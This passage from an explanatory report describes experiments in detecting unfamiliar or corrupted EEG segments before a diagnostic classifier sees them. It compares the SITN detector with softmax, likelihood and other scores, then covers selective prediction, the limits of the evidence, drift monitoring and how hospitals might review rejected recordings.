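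Bomatter and Gouk used two clinical datasets. TUAB has recordings from more than 2,300 people, which neurologists labelled as normal or abnormal. CAUEEG has recordings from 1,122 people diagnosed as normal or as having mild cognitive impairment or dementia. They cut the recordings into two-second segments, each with 19 channels sampled 100 times a second, and put all of a person's segments in the same split. On each dataset they trained a diagnostic classifier and, without using labels, a flow matching model.

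They then altered the test segments in five ways, each meant to imitate a change that could plausibly occur in practice:

- Resampling to 125, 150 or 200 Hz, which makes the signal look stretched and smooth to a model that expects 100 Hz.
- Shuffling 10%, 50% or 100% of the channels, as if someone had plugged electrodes into the wrong sockets. The mildest version swaps just two.
- Changing the reference against which the voltages are measured, in three different ways.
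- Filtering out slow activity below 2, 4 or 8 Hz (a high-pass filter).
- Filtering out fast activity above 45, 30 or 15 Hz (a low-pass filter).

The table shows AUROCs on TUAB for the strongest version of each change. The example of a new reference is the bipolar montage, which records differences between pairs of electrodes.

| Change | Softmax confidence | Energy | Raw likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
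|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 200 Hz | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Bipolar reference | 0.752 | 0.621 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| High-pass filter, 8 Hz | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Low-pass filter, 15 Hz | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

The failure of likelihoods on house numbers also occurs here, in a medical signal. The strongest low-pass filter removes fast, unpredictable activity and leaves a smooth signal. The model gives this signal a higher likelihood than it gives nearly any real segment, and completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods. Typicality works well on the low-pass filter because it flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Reversing the likelihood would give 0.984 on the low-pass filter but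 only 0.060 on the bipolar reference.

The classifier's scores mostly performed close to chance. ODIN and ASH, two other classifier-based scores, did no better overall. Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's features was more useful for some changes, reaching 0.925 for one new reference on CAUEEG, but it fell to 0.153 for the 8 Hz high-pass filter on the same dataset.

SITN had the best score for every change to TUAB, although mild changes were much harder to detect. Its AUROC was 0.754 with two channels swapped and 0.604 with the 2 Hz high-pass filter. On CAUEEG, DoSE beat SITN in six of the fifteen conditions, usually by a small margin, so a hospital should test both.

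Hospitals often have little data, so Bomatter and Gouk also trained on smaller samples, starting with five segments from each of 25 people. Even with that little data, SITN detected the 200 Hz resampling surprisingly well. Adding people improved detection more than adding the same number of segments from people already in the sample.

### Declining to diagnose

A system that can decline to answer makes selective predictions. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its accuracy is calculated only on those inputs. Bomatter and Gouk measured both on TUAB, first on the original segments alone and then with copies resampled to 200 Hz added.

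The SITN test is calibrated to reject 1% of normal segments. The softmax test uses held-out data to convert each confidence value into an estimated probability that the diagnosis is correct, and rejects segments below 60%. The combined system gives a diagnosis only if a segment passes both tests.

| Rejection by | Coverage, originals | Accuracy, originals | Coverage, mixture | Accuracy, mixture |
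|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

With one altered copy for each original, the drop in accuracy from 80.5% to 67.5% implies an accuracy of about 54.5% on the altered segments, where guessing would give about 50%. The coverage figures imply that SITN accepted only about 0.5% of the altered segments. Softmax confidence accepted about 90% of them, compared with 88.1% of the originals, so the classifier's confidence was no lower on the altered segments even though it classified them little better than chance.

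Softmax confidence was still the better predictor of errors on the original segments. Some EEGs are hard to classify however many similar ones the classifier has trained on, and its class probabilities reflect this. SITN's generative model uses neither the labels nor the classifier, so its scores contain no direct information about which familiar cases are ambiguous. These scores were mostly unrelated to accuracy on the original segments, although accuracy was lower for the 1% scored as most unusual.

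Softmax confidence also failed at the top of its range, where accuracy dropped. SITN did not have this problem. Bomatter and Gouk consider their results strong support for Li and colleagues' view that classifier scores measure uncertainty about labels rather than how unfamiliar an input is.

The combined system's coverage was only 43.7%, largely because half of the segments in the mixture were altered and it was right to reject them. If only 1% of a clinic's segments were altered, coverage would be about 86%. The softmax threshold would then cause most rejections, and about 16% of the diagnoses the system gave would still be wrong.

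SITN rejected 1.5% of the originals instead of the intended 1%, which Bomatter and Gouk regard as close to the target. A difference of this size is unsurprising when many segments come from the same people, but a hospital with a fixed number of reviewers would have to plan for it.

### How far the EEG results extend

All the changes in the main experiment are artificial. This made it possible to compare each altered segment with its original, but a hospital may encounter quite different changes. Checking the sampling rate stored with the recording could catch the resampling error without a generative model. The detector is most valuable for faults that nobody thought to check for, which are also the hardest to simulate.

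The rejection results in the table also use a change that SITN detects almost perfectly. With the mildest high-pass filter, SITN would fail to reject most altered segments. This matters less if the classifier still works on those segments, as it partly did in some conditions, such as the low-pass filter on CAUEEG.

In a separate experiment, Bomatter and Gouk trained models on one person's brain signals during imagined hand movements and tested them on eight other people. SITN clearly separated the training participant from the others. Compared with the training participant, accuracy was considerably lower for six of the eight but higher for the other two. Rejecting those two would have been correct if the detector was meant to find unfamiliar people, but a mistake if it was meant to prevent errors.

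Bomatter and Gouk are also two of SITN's three inventors, and they ran the competing methods themselves. The comparison leaves out classifiers trained with auxiliary outliers because it assumes the builder has none. An independent test on recordings from several hospitals, with naturally occurring faults, would be much stronger evidence for clinical use.

### Once the detector is running

For every input, the system should log the score, the p-value, the versions of the model and calibration set, and the equipment settings. With SITN, it should also log the two statistics separately, since they indicate different kinds of fault. When a person reviews an alarm, the log should record what they found and whether the classifier's answer was right.

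Reviewing only alarms cannot reveal outliers the detector missed. Random checks of accepted inputs help when misses are common, but in the base-rate example with a 5% false-alarm rate, only about one accepted input in 19,000 is an outlier. A more efficient test is to regularly send known faults through the system, such as a part of the wrong type or a copy of an EEG with two channels swapped, and record how many the detector catches.

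The p-values can give early warning of drift. One method that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe starts a running product at 1 and multiplies it by $\tfrac12 p^{-1/2}$ after each input. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise it from 1 to 125.

If the p-values are valid given everything that came before, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 while the data stay normal. P-values from a fixed calibration set do not fully meet this condition, so a total of 100 is a reason to investigate rather than proof of drift.

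Someone then has to look at the inputs. A rise in high scores may mean that normal data have become more varied, or that outliers resembling unusual normal data have started to arrive. Balachandran proves that these cases cannot always be told apart using unlabelled data. When 5% of inputs are outliers, a procedure that keeps false alarms at 10% under harmless drift can catch at most 69% of outliers in the worst case.

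For the same reason, a detector should not retrain itself on its own unchecked decisions. Balachandran tested detectors that add suspicious inputs to a store of example outliers. When outliers were uncommon and arrived in bursts, normal inputs soon made up over 90% of the stored examples, and the average AUROC fell by 0.163.

*ConformalGuard* recommends that after any change to the model, the builder freeze it, score a fresh set of normal inputs and recompute the threshold before using the model. It also warns that inputs confirmed as normal are seldom a random sample. If they include only inputs that the old detector accepted, the highest normal scores will be missing and the new threshold will cause too many false alarms. A better calibration set is a random sample of all recent inputs, from which reviewers have removed the outliers.

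An EEG rejected as unfamiliar should first go to a technician, who can check the electrodes and settings and repeat the recording if necessary. One rejected as familiar but ambiguous should go to a neurologist. Both decisions are easier for a whole recording than for a two-second segment. A 20-minute recording has 600 segments, of which SITN would reject about 9 on average if nothing were wrong and nearly all if the sampling rate were wrong.

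The hospital also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is available. If the model's diagnosis appears on the screen anyway, a busy doctor may rely on it, so the safer default is to withhold it until someone has reviewed the recording.
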